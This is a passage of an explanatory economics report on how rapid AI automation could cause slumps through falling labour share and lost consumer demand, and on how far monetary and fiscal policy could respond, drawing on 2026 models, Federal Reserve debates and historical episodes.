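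| Financing | Shares and bonds, often through stacked holding companies | Profits and shares, with heavy telecom debt | Mostly profits until 2025, with much more debt in 2026 |
| Trigger of the downturn | Recession and share crash in 1929, then bank failures and tight money | Falling share prices and business investment | None yet |
| Fall in output | About 26% | Well under 1% | None yet |
| Productivity afterwards | Total factor productivity up 1.9–2.3% a year, 1929–1941 | Output per hour up slightly more than 3% a year, 2001–2004 | Not yet known |

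## Job losses, wages and consumer demand

The crashes of 1929 and 2000 began with losses for investors. Rapid automation could also cause a slump while investors are still making money, because workers who lose their jobs or accept lower pay buy less. The economy would then produce less than before, even though automation had increased how much it could produce.

### How automation can lead to a slump

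Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, modelled an economy in which this happens. Production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, while machines can do only a share, J, which rises as AI improves. Machines are cheaper wherever they can do the work, so firms automate as much as they can. Output is:

Y = (a·K/J)^J · (b·L/(1−J))^(1−J)

K is capital, L is labour, and a and b measure how productive each is. The production function resembles the one in the standard business-cycle model, except that its exponents change as automation spreads. Owners of capital receive a share J of national income (the capital share), and workers receive the rest (the labour share).

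Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Capital owners, who represent the richest tenth of the population, also enjoy holding wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Dollar wages adjust slowly, so when spending falls short of what the economy can produce, firms cut jobs.

Simple accounting gives the size of the slump. Everything the economy produces goes to workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment. Workers consume their whole share, (1−J)·Y, so the remaining J·Y must equal owners' consumption plus investment:

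Y = (owners' consumption + investment) / J

Suppose owners' consumption and investment add up to 40 and the capital share is 0.40. Output is then 100, of which workers earn and spend 60. If AI raises the capital share to 0.44 while owners' consumption and investment stay at 40, output falls to 90.9 and workers' income falls by 15%, to 50.9. Owners' consumption and investment would have to rise to 44 to bring output back to 100.

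Owners receive a larger share of income but don't spend more, because their total income is still 40 (44% of 90.9). Each firm automated to cut its costs and sell more, but together the firms shrank the market they sell to. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. In their model, firms also have no reason to invest more, because they expect weak sales to continue.

### Why the central bank's response matters

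Output falls in this way if the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. If the bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. Fornaro and Wolf illustrate both cases with a capital share that rises from 0.40 to 0.43. The table shows the long-run results implied by their equations, with output before automation set at 100.

| | Before automation | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
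|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

Under full employment, investment drives the boom at first because firms need more machines to make full use of the technology. Workers' consumption initially falls because the labour share drops before the new machines arrive. It recovers later, when output has grown so much that workers' 57% share is worth more than their original 60% share.

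Keeping everyone employed can cause inflation early in the transition. Before firms have added any capital, the rise in automation increases potential output by only 0.6%, while the labour share falls from 60% to 57%. Employers will keep the whole workforce only if real wages fall by 4.4%. If wages in dollars don't change, prices have to rise by 4.6% for that to happen. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, half of the automation arrives in the first year, so inflation is about 2% that year. A central bank that insisted on stable prices would have to accept higher unemployment.

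AI could lower inflation by making production cheaper, as people often expect. In this model, with this fall in the labour share, that would require output per worker to rise by more than 5% straight away. Automation raises inflation most when it displaces many workers for a small gain in productivity.

Later, interest rates may not be able to fall far enough. The natural rate of interest, which keeps the economy at full employment with stable inflation, rises during the investment boom and then drops below its starting point because workers receive a smaller share of income. The 5.5% in the table is the return on business capital. Safe bonds pay about 5 percentage points less in the model, so their real return starts at 0.5% and would have to fall slightly below zero. Fornaro and Wolf assume the central bank can't push it that low, a limit known as the zero lower bound. Output then stays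 below potential, and weak sales discourage investment.

The limit is probably tighter in the model than in practice. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2% can lower the real interest rate to about −2% by cutting its own rate to zero, which would be more than enough here.

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour because they help with both problems. Suppose the capital share has risen to 0.44 and the government pays 6.7% of firms' wage bills, financed by a tax on capital owners. Workers again receive 60% of national income, and output returns to 100 even if owners' consumption and investment stay at 40. Hiring also becomes cheaper for firms, so the central bank can maintain employment with less inflation. If the economy is already at full employment, however, the extra consumption pushes up interest rates and crowds out investment.

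Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. No central bank would hold its rate fixed for decades while 13% of jobs were missing, so that case is a benchmark for how much policy has to do. It also exaggerates the difference between workers' and owners' spending. Suppose workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 35 cents, which is closer to most estimates. With investment unchanged, a rise in the capital share from 0.40 to 0.43 then reduces output by about 4% instead of 7%, which is still as large as the fall in the 2008 recession.

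### Why firms might automate too much

Firms may have no reason to stop laying off workers even if they can all see that layoffs will hurt sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm gets the full savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose the seven firms in an industry pay each worker $100,000 a year for a job that AI could do for $30,000. A worker who loses one of these jobs recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore costs the industry $35,000 in sales. The firm that automates it saves $70,000 and loses only a seventh of those sales, or $5,000.

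Some jobs are harder to automate than others. If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises by $1,000 per job for each percentage point of jobs already automated, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, at which point fitting AI into the next job would cost $65,000. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at 35%. Their profits would then rise by about $6,100 per original job, compared with $1,600 when each decides alone. Workers would also be better off, because fewer would lose their jobs.

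More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop automating at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales, while firms in an industry with very many competitors would continue to 70%. More productive AI also makes the problem worse, because firms automate partly to take customers from one another, and these gains cancel out when they all do it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive. In this example the tax would be $30,000 per automated job, which equals the sales that the other six firms lose when a job is automated. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision, because the same number of automated jobs maximises profit before and after tax. A promise to automate less wouldn't last either, since every firm would gain by breaking it.

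The model explains excessive automation better than it explains a slump. Firms in the basic version produce the same quantity however many people they lay off, so lower demand reduces prices and profits but not output. The model also covers only one industry. If the owners of a software company spend their gains on building work, the software industry loses sales but builders gain some. Output falls across the economy only if total spending falls and wages or prices adjust slowly, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

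### Mortgages and loans that depend on white-collar pay

Job losses could do more damage if the people who lose their jobs have large debts. The first version of *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), published in March, stress-tested the US economy against a scenario in which AI reduces the incomes of well-paid office workers, whose mortgages and spending habits depend on stable pay.

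In the stress test, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required loan payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. That chance rises to about 7% after a permanent pay cut of 10%, 18% after a cut of 20%, and 40% after a cut of 30%. Each further cut raises the risk by more than the last, because the borrower has less income to spare. A bank that judged the loan safe at the outset could have assessed the borrower's record correctly but misjudged the future of the borrower's occupation.

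Mortgage debt and high earners' spending are both large enough to matter to the economy. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and the best-paid fifth of households account for 47–65% of consumer spending, depending on the survey. In the stress test, a 10% fall in these households' income reduces total consumption by 4.7–6.5%, but this assumes that they cut spending in full proportion to income. Many have savings and could cut spending by less, at least for a while.

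Business contracts can also depend on white-collar jobs. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so a bank that lays off 1,000 analysts may also cancel 1,000 subscriptions. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that their revenue would keep growing. Layoffs in banking could therefore cause losses for lenders with no direct connection to banking.

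Widespread defaults would still require pay to stay low and many borrowers to be affected at the same time and unable to refinance. House prices in Detroit fell by 40% when car manufacturing collapsed in the 2000s, and prices in Houston fell by 30% after the oil bust of the 1980s, but neither local slump caused a national crisis. AI could hit San Francisco, Seattle and New York at the same time, which would be harder for lenders to absorb.

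In the median of 2,000 simulations with different assumptions, new jobs absorbed the displaced workers and no crisis followed. In about 14%, demand fell short by more than 30%. That share depends on the range of assumptions used, so it is not the probability of a crisis. The simulations also assume that people spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar of capital income, while other research suggests 30 to 40 cents, so they probably exaggerate how much demand would fall.

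### What could replace the lost spending

The consultancy Capital Economics argues that a technology can hurt one industry without hurting the whole economy. If AI replaces travel agents, the agents have less to spend, but travellers pay less for their holidays and can spend the difference on something else. The danger is that a few technology companies keep the gains as profit and save them.

Lower prices don't necessarily prevent a slump, though. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, competition already forces firms to pass on their savings through lower prices. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, an hour's pay buys 1.4% more, but employment falls by 13%, so workers as a group can buy almost 12% less. Lower prices also don't reduce mortgage payments that are fixed in dollars.

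New jobs would solve the problem more directly. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, if displaced workers soon found new jobs at their old pay, automation would not reduce demand. If the new jobs paid more, each firm's automation would help its competitors, and firms would automate too little. New kinds of work have offset much of past automation, but people who lose long-held jobs have usually suffered large, lasting income losses. If automation takes five years and the new occupations take fifteen to develop, the economy could have a long slump in between.

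Higher investment could fill the gap in the meantime. In the accounting example, the rise in the capital share from 0.40 to 0.44 requires extra spending worth 4% of output. Furman estimates that the extra spending on data centres adds only about 0.3% of GDP to American producers' sales, so the current boom could offset only a small rise in the capital share. The boom would also end once firms had built what they needed, while the fall in the labour share could be permanent.

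Owners could also spend more. In the example with seven firms, the excess automation would disappear if owners spent half of their savings from automation on the industry's products, as workers do with their income. People with very high incomes usually spend less than half of each extra dollar. But many American workers own shares through their pensions, so some of the profits would go to people who are more likely to spend them.

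These replies make a deep slump seem less likely, but most depend on timing. Investment comes well before new occupations appear, so the most dangerous period may be after the data centres are finished and before displaced workers have found comparable jobs.

### A single slump or larger swings

A slump caused by automation does not by itself make the economy permanently more volatile. Suppose output grows by 2% in nineteen years out of twenty and falls by 7% in the year when the capital share rises. The standard deviation of growth over the whole period is about 2 percentage points, entirely because of that one year. Workers could be worse off for decades afterward because employment and wages are lower, even if neither fluctuates more than before.

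The accounting suggests that a higher capital share has no lasting effect on volatility. Output equals the sum of owners' consumption and investment divided by the capital share, so a 5% fall in that sum lowers output by 5% whether the share is 0.40 or 0.44. The share adds to volatility only when it changes. Each rise causes a slump, so a series of AI breakthroughs, each followed by a wave of layoffs, could cause several.

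Volatility could rise for longer if the transition changed how people respond to later shocks. Households that have used up their savings have to cut spending almost as much as their income falls. Suppose owners receive 40% of income and keep their spending fixed. If workers cut spending by 85 cents for each dollar of income they lose, a $1 billion drop in investment reduces output by about $2.0 billion. If workers have no savings left and cut spending by 95 cents, output falls by $2.3 billion. The drop would be larger if borrowers were heavily indebted or the central bank had already cut its rate to zero.

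Automation could also make every recession worse, if firms tend to wait for a recession before they replace people.

### Do firms automate during recessions?

In the United States, routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, have mostly disappeared in recessions. These jobs follow set procedures and are relatively easy to automate. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost nine tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s had disappeared within a year of a recession. These jobs did not come back when output recovered, which made the recoveries "jobless". US employment used to grow by just over 5% in the two years after a recession, but after recessions since 1990 it has grown by just under 1% in the same length of time.

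A firm has good reasons to wait for a downturn before automating. Reorganising an office disrupts production, and the disruption costs less when orders are low. Managers may also find it easier to justify layoffs to staff and the public when sales are falling.

The timing of job losses can affect volatility more than their total number. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs evenly over ten years, retirements could absorb most of the losses. If the same losses all came in a recession that would have eliminated 2% of jobs anyway, employment would fall by 7%, more than it did after the 2008 crisis.

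However, the American pattern doesn't seem to hold in rich countries generally. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985 in 28 industries, some much more reliant on routine work than others. If technology caused jobless recoveries, employment should have recovered more slowly after 1985, especially in the industries with the most routine work.

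Graetz and Michaels found that across 17 countries, GDP recovered more slowly from recessions after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with more routine work did no worse than before, and the results were similar for industries where robots could replace more of the work. In the United States alone, they found slower recoveries in routine industries. The technology was available in all 17 countries, so something about the United States must also have mattered. They mention longer unemployment benefits and weaker unions as possible causes.

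One partial exception was that, across all the countries, employment in industries that relied heavily on computers grew more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second. The study's data were annual, which blurs the dates of short recessions, and ended long before generative AI. The study shows that automation need not be concentrated in recessions, but AI could still follow the American pattern in the United States, where firms can dismiss people more easily than in most of Europe.

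A recession can also delay automation. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, pointed out that uncertainty during the pandemic gave firms a reason to replace workers with robots, which can't catch a virus, but also reduced demand, which made a new robot worth less. A firm that rents AI software by the month risks much less money than one that buys robots, so weak sales are less likely to make it delay automating.

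### How the threat of automation affects wages

Automation can make employment more volatile even if firms only threaten to use it. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, argue that workers ask for smaller raises when their employer could replace them with a machine. In their model, the threat is strongest in booms, when workers could otherwise win higher pay. It is weaker in slumps, so wages fall less than they otherwise would. This makes wages less volatile over the business cycle and unemployment more volatile.

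Steady wages lead to larger swings in hiring because a firm's profit on each worker is usually a small part of what the worker produces. Suppose a worker produces $100 an hour and is paid $95, leaving the firm $5. If productivity and the wage both fall by 2%, the profit falls to $4.90. If productivity falls by 2% but the wage stays at $95, the profit falls to $3. A 40% fall in the profit from each new worker gives the firm a strong reason to stop hiring.

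The mechanism reverses during a boom. If the worker produces $102 and still earns $95, the profit rises to $7, and firms compete to hire. Leduc and Liu find that this effect helps explain why US unemployment and job vacancies vary so much more than wages, which is hard to reproduce in standard models.

AI may not strengthen this effect. If AI makes the threat of replacing workers equally strong in good years and bad ones, it will lower wages without making them more rigid. Employment becomes more volatile only if the threat rises and falls with the business cycle. AI subscriptions cost little to start or cancel, so firms may be able to threaten replacement as credibly in a slump as in a boom. In that case, wages could fall faster in slumps than they do in Leduc and Liu's model, and firms would keep more workers. Workers' incomes would still fall, though, so consumer demand would not be much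 more stable.

### AI and employment in 2026

Some companies have already cut many jobs and cited AI as the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, and that its chief executive expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. They also report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in more than half the cases.

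These numbers are small nationally. American employers dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 100,000 layoffs in a year are about half a percent of the annual total. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI, since investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak sales. But layoff counts leave out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

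A hiring freeze would most affect young people looking for their first job. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the most exposed occupations had not seen a similar decline. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the fall among young workers.

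Wage data so far give only weak evidence that AI is displacing workers. The March stress test compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI existed, and the additional slowdown after 2019 was not statistically significant.

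Many studies have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations as a whole. Meng and Chen show in the December version of their paper that this doesn't mean AI has displaced few workers. They calculated how far employment would have fallen if employers had turned all the time that workers report saving with AI into job cuts, and checked whether the data could rule out a fall that large.

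Meng and Chen's surveys are too imprecise to show whether employers turned the time saved by AI into job cuts. Suppose people in one occupation use AI for 10% of their working hours and people in another don't use it at all. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in the first occupation would have fallen by about 3.6% relative to the second. The estimates are consistent with a fall of up to 3.9%, but also with no fall at all.

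Even if everyone used AI for 10% of their hours and employers turned all the time saved into job cuts, the fall in employment would be modest compared with a recession if it were spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Employment would be about 0.9% lower each year than it would otherwise have been. US unemployment is still low, so any displacement so far has not caused a general slump. But employers may no longer need to refill the jobs they cut in the next recession.

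## How far monetary and fiscal policy could steady the economy

Governments and central banks can soften a slump or cool a boom, but they can also make the swings larger if they act too late or misjudge the problem. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman worked out how accurate they have to be. Suppose output would have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around its trend if policymakers did nothing, and the effects of policy on output have a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of output is then 2² + 1² + 2·2·1·c, where c is the correlation between the original swings and the effects of policy.

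If policy always pushes against the swings in exact proportion (a correlation of −1), the standard deviation falls to 1 point. It falls only to 1.7 at a correlation of −0.5, and rises to 2.2 if policy is unrelated to the swings. Policy steadies the economy only if the correlation is below −0.25. For policy twice as strong, the threshold is −0.5, so policymakers who are unsure what is happening should usually do less.

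### What a central bank has to estimate

To offset a productivity boom or a fall in demand, a central bank needs to know potential output, the natural rate of interest and how long the shock will last. It can't observe any of them. The rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows what happens when it gets the first two wrong:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, r* is the natural rate, π is inflation, 2 is the inflation target and x is the output gap, all in per cent.

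Suppose inflation is 2%, the natural rate of interest is 1%, and AI has raised both output and potential output by 2%. The output gap is zero, so the right interest rate is 3%. A central bank that has missed the rise in potential output thinks the gap is 2% and sets the rate at 4%, one percentage point too high. In most models, keeping the rate one point too high for a year reduces output by less than 1%, a modest loss. But after two years of very fast automation, the error in potential output could exceed 5%, which would make the rate more than 2.5 points too high.

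If a central bank misjudges the natural rate, its interest rate will be off by the same amount. In a productivity boom, this error pushes the interest rate in the opposite direction from an error about potential output. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) uses the standard result that the natural rate rises with expected growth, because people who expect to be richer want to spend now. Suppose AI raises both potential growth and the natural rate by 1 percentage point, and the central bank notices neither change. Its interest rate is 1 point too low at first. But the bank also underestimates potential output by a further 1% each year, which raises its interest rate by half a point a year. The two errors cancel after two years, and after four the rate is 1 point too high. The bank would therefore stimulate the boom for the first two years and hold the economy back after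 that.

How long a shock lasts matters because changes in interest rates work slowly. In the one-line model of growth used earlier, less than 1% of a shock's initial effect on growth remains after four quarters if ρ is 0.3, compared with 24% if ρ is 0.7. A rate cut that takes a year to work therefore comes too late in the first case but can still help in the second.

### Misreading productivity in the 1970s and 1990s

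In the 1970s the Federal Reserve overestimated potential output. The economist Athanasios Orphanides compared officials' estimates from the time with later ones. Productivity growth had slowed, but officials took years to recognise this, and for much of the decade their estimates of potential output seem to have been more than 5% too high. They mistook a mild slump for a deep one and kept interest rates too low.

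Orphanides also found that Taylor's rule, applied to the figures available at the time, gives interest rates close to those the Fed set. This challenges the view that the Fed simply responded too weakly to inflation. If he is right, a better rule would not have helped much without better estimates. Taylor objected that economists at the time did not take the official estimates of potential output seriously.

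In the late 1990s the danger was the reverse. Unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4% in 2000, while many economists thought that unemployment much below 6% would push up inflation. Several Fed officials wanted to raise rates in 1996. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, argued that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed, because profits were rising even though firms weren't raising prices much. He also found it implausible that productivity in many service industries had been falling for years, as the official data implied. The Fed raised its rate only once between early 1996 and the middle of 1999, by a quarter of a point, and inflation stayed close to 2%.

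This episode is a better argument for patience about raising rates than for cutting them. Greenspan's Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, when demand kept growing faster than supply. Yung reported in February, in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, that Fed officials took the 1990s as a reason to be patient about rate cuts and pointed out that globalisation had helped hold inflation down.

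Greenspan could check his guess against inflation, since fast growth without rising inflation suggests that potential output is higher than estimated. AI looks less promising by that test so far. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was 3.7% in August 2026, according to *In Our Time*, a speech by the current Fed chairman (Warsh, 2026). But expensive oil and tariffs also raised prices, so high inflation doesn't prove that AI has failed to raise potential output.

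Productivity data can mislead in the early years too. If a firm has 5% of its staff testing software and reorganising files instead of serving customers, its output per worker falls for a while, even if the work later raises it. Lenzu warns that AI could lower effective productivity in this way at first. A central bank that extrapolated from those years would make the error Greenspan avoided, while one that assumed large gains were coming could repeat the error of the 1970s.

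### Slack, costs and inflation

AI could also change how much inflation a given output gap causes. In Lenzu's framework, inflation depends on expected future inflation and on firms' costs:

π = β·(expected inflation) + λ·(χx + w + τ − a)

Costs rise with the output gap, x, and χ measures how steeply. They also rise when inputs such as labour, chips or electricity become unusually expensive (w) or when borrowing and hiring are harder than usual (τ), and they fall when firms become more efficient (a). λ measures how strongly firms pass these costs on in their prices.

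λ depends partly on θ, the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter, through the term (1−θ)(1−βθ)/θ. Suppose AI makes it easier to reset prices, so that 30% of firms do so each quarter instead of 25%. With β at 0.99, λ rises by 53%. Suppose better planning also makes costs a third less sensitive to output. The two changes almost cancel, and an overheating economy produces about as much inflation as before. But a shortage of chips or electricity now raises inflation by half as much again, because better planning does nothing to offset the larger λ in that case.

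Other effects could reverse this result. Firms that run down their inventories or depend on a few suppliers would see costs rise faster in a boom. Pricing software that sets prices close to competitors' would make firms slower to pass on their own costs. Lenzu concludes that the net effect is ambiguous and recommends that central banks watch firms' costs and pricing directly instead of relying only on past relationships between slack and inflation.

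### Four paths for the natural rate

The BIS simulated four possible futures for AI in its 2026 annual report. In its model, capital owners and workers spend different shares of their income, and firms invest in further automation only if they expect enough customers.

| Path | Growth of output | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Rises |
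| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its starting point |

With transformative AI, the labour share falls towards zero. It falls less in the demand bottleneck case, but displaced workers still buy so little that firms stop automating.

The last three paths look alike to a central bank at first, because growth and the natural rate rise in each. Raising interest rates is therefore correct in all three, but under the demand bottleneck the bank later has to cut them below where they started, similar to the pattern Fornaro and Wolf found. According to the BIS, the path depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition erodes those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete. Nobody knows these values yet, so a bank can't safely commit to any of the four paths.

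### Where Federal Reserve officials disagree

Fed officials broadly agree that AI has so far added more to demand than to supply. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, made this point in October and called the change a shock, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). The Fed had raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in September, its first increase since 2023.

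Policymakers disagree about how long the pressure on prices will last. Axios' *Warsh* (2026) reported in July that Warsh thought AI spending might raise prices without causing lasting inflation. This is possible if other firms and workers don't respond by raising their own prices and wages. If AI demand makes 2% of what households buy 25% more expensive, inflation would then be half a point higher for a year before falling back. But Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that AI price rises were spilling over into unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*). Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, took a middle position, expecting pressure in the near term and modest disinflation within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

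By November, many of Warsh's colleagues had signalled support for further rate rises, while his speech on AI that month did not mention inflation (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Their views are closer than this suggests, because in August Warsh had called prices the Fed's predominant concern.

The second disagreement is about the level of interest rates that AI will eventually require. Warsh has argued that higher productivity could let the Fed cut rates. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, thinks demand for data centres may have raised the natural rate, and governor Michael Barr saw no case for lower rates in the evidence up to February, according to Continuum Economics. In terms of Taylor's rule, Warsh emphasises potential output and Jefferson emphasises the natural rate. Both could be right at different times, because the natural rate can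 rise as soon as people expect faster growth, while the gain in potential output takes years to build up.

For now, the rule supports those who want higher rates. With inflation at 3.7%, a natural rate of 1% and no output gap, it gives an interest rate of about 5.6%, compared with the Fed's 3.6% in August. The rule would give 3.6% only if output were almost 4% below potential, which is hard to reconcile with Warsh's judgement that the economy was at full employment. Even if underlying inflation was only 3%, because the rest came from oil and other temporary causes, output would have to be almost 2% below potential. Warsh doubts that any such rule is reliable enough to follow.

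Officials would also have to judge why unemployment had risen. Cook said in February that AI unemployment might not be slack in the usual sense, so boosting demand could raise inflation without reducing unemployment, according to investingLive's *AI could trigger most significant reorganization of work in generations*. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 6%. If the displaced workers lack the skills for the jobs on offer, the lowest sustainable unemployment rate may also be 6%, and the Fed shouldn't cut interest rates. If they are unemployed because spending has fallen, output is perhaps 4% below potential, and under Taylor's rule the Fed would cut rates by 2 percentage points.

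Job vacancies would help tell these cases apart, because they stay high when workers lack the right skills and fall when demand is weak. BIS staff found some sign of a skills mismatch in the economies most advanced in adopting AI, although these economies differ from others in many ways. The staff recommended that central banks move gradually, which fits Friedman's arithmetic. Gradual moves are harder to defend in a bust, when a central bank has to reverse quickly. Warsh has largely stopped announcing rate decisions in advance, partly because he thinks doing so makes it harder to change course.

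### Taxes and benefits that adjust on their own

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that support incomes in a downturn without any new decision. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and many receive unemployment benefit, so they cut their spending by less. This weakens the propagation of a shock, though it doesn't make the initial shock smaller. Suppose households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of income. Without any stabilisers, a $1 billion fall in investment reduces output by $2.5 billion. If lower taxes and higher benefits replace 30% of lost income, output falls by $1.7 billion.

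A shift of income from wages to capital would reduce revenue from the taxes that US governments rely on most. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings from work, provide about a third of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax provides about a tenth. Wages also make up most of the income that people report on their tax returns.

Suppose income worth 3% of GDP moves from wages to profits. If the government taxes wages at 25%, it loses revenue worth 0.75% of GDP. It could recover about 0.63% by taxing the profits at the corporate rate of 21%. But companies can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so those that spend all their extra profit on servers may pay no tax on it that year. The annual shortfall is between 0.1% and 0.75% of GDP, before counting any tax on dividends. A shortfall of that size is manageable on its own, but it would come just as more people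 needed help.

Tax revenue would also become more volatile, because profits and capital gains swing more than wages. At the federal level this partly helps, since taxes fall automatically in a crash and that supports spending. However, the tax relief would go mainly to people who would have cut their spending only a little. If workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 35 cents, a $10 billion fall in taxes preserves $8.5 billion of spending when it goes to workers but only $3.5 billion when it goes to owners. State governments face a worse problem, because almost all of them have to balance their budgets, so when revenue collapses they have to cut spending or raise taxes during the slump.

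Unemployment insurance suits short layoffs better than long displacement. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a few stop after about 12. Suppose an office worker loses a job paying $120,000 a year and needs two years to find comparable work. If her state pays a maximum of $600 a week for 26 weeks, she receives $15,600, or 6.5% of her lost pay.

In a severe recession, states with high and rising unemployment can add 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits, and Congress has often added more. But if AI displaced people in a few occupations while unemployment elsewhere stayed low, those extensions might never start. Unemployment insurance also pays nothing to graduates who can't find a first job, or to workers who take a new job at much lower pay. Wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost wages, would help the second group. The United States has tried it only on a small scale,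 mainly for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

### How public debt limits the response

High public debt makes a large response more expensive. The change in debt relative to GDP is roughly:

change in debt = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt + primary deficit

The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments. If debt equals 100% of GDP and the interest rate is 2 points below the growth rate, a government can run a primary deficit of 2% of GDP without raising its debt ratio. If the interest rate is 1 point above the growth rate, it needs a primary surplus of 1% of GDP to keep the ratio from rising. According to the BIS, interest rates were far below growth rates before the pandemic but are now above them in many countries. Yet rich countries' primary deficits, adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1% over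 the previous two decades.

Faster growth from AI would help government finances less than it seems. If growth and interest rates both rise by 1 percentage point, the gap between them doesn't change. Governments would still benefit for a while, because they pay the higher rate only on new borrowing, but many have large amounts of debt to refinance soon.

Governments' room to support the economy is not fixed. If a slump added 4% of GDP to the deficit for three years, debt would rise by about 12% of GDP, and most rich countries could probably borrow that much. Borrowing would be easiest if inflation were low, because interest rates would fall. It would be harder if an AI bust came while inflation was still high, as it is now. The central bank would be reluctant to cut rates and lenders might demand higher ones, so the government would have less room to borrow just when it had to do more. The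 BIS recommends responding to energy shocks with temporary payments to the people most affected, which cost less than broad subsidies and are easier to end. The same reasoning applies to a short AI slump, but temporary payments would not solve a permanent fall in the labour share.

### Which measures could work in time

The table gives rough times for the main measures in the United States.

| Measure | Time to decide | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
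|---|---|---|---|
| Existing taxes and benefits | None | Weeks | Benefits usually end within six months |
| Emergency central bank lending | Days | Days | Does not replace lost wages |
| Interest-rate cuts | Days to weeks | A year or more for the full effect | Limited room before rates reach zero |
| Cheques or longer benefits | Weeks to months | Weeks | Congress has to agree |
| Employment subsidies | Months or longer | Weeks | Employers also collect them for jobs they would have kept |
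| Retraining | Months or longer | Years | Nobody knows which skills AI will leave in demand |

Emergency lending is the best response to a credit freeze because it can reach sound borrowers before they fail. It is harder to arrange for private credit funds than for banks, since the Fed has less information about the funds and would need to find a way to lend to their borrowers.

Interest-rate cuts could counter much of an ordinary bust, but they might not be enough for a severe one. The Fed's rate was just under 4% after the September increase, so the Fed had less than 4 points to cut before reaching zero. It cut by 4.75 points in 2001 and by about 5 points in 2007 and 2008. Part of any cut may also fail to reach borrowers. If fear of defaults raised the premium that companies pay by 2 points, the first 2 points of cuts would only offset that increase.

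Congress can act quickly when the emergency is obvious. In 2020 the first relief payments reached households about three weeks after it passed the law authorizing them. An automation slump would probably be less obvious, with rising output, a strong stock market and economists arguing over whether AI had caused the layoffs.

Congress could avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance when to act. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed automatic payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. If that low were 4.0%, payments would begin at 4.5%, long before most slumps reach their worst point. But this trigger misses people who give up looking for work, because they don't count as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be more likely to catch a slump caused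 by automation.

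## What greater volatility would mean for political stability

Most measures that could soften a slump need a government with enough support to pass them, and a slump can take that support away. The political harm depends on the slump's cause. Banking crises, ordinary recessions, the permanent loss of a kind of work, and worry about future income have had quite different political effects, and not all four involve volatility.

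### Banking crises and ordinary recessions

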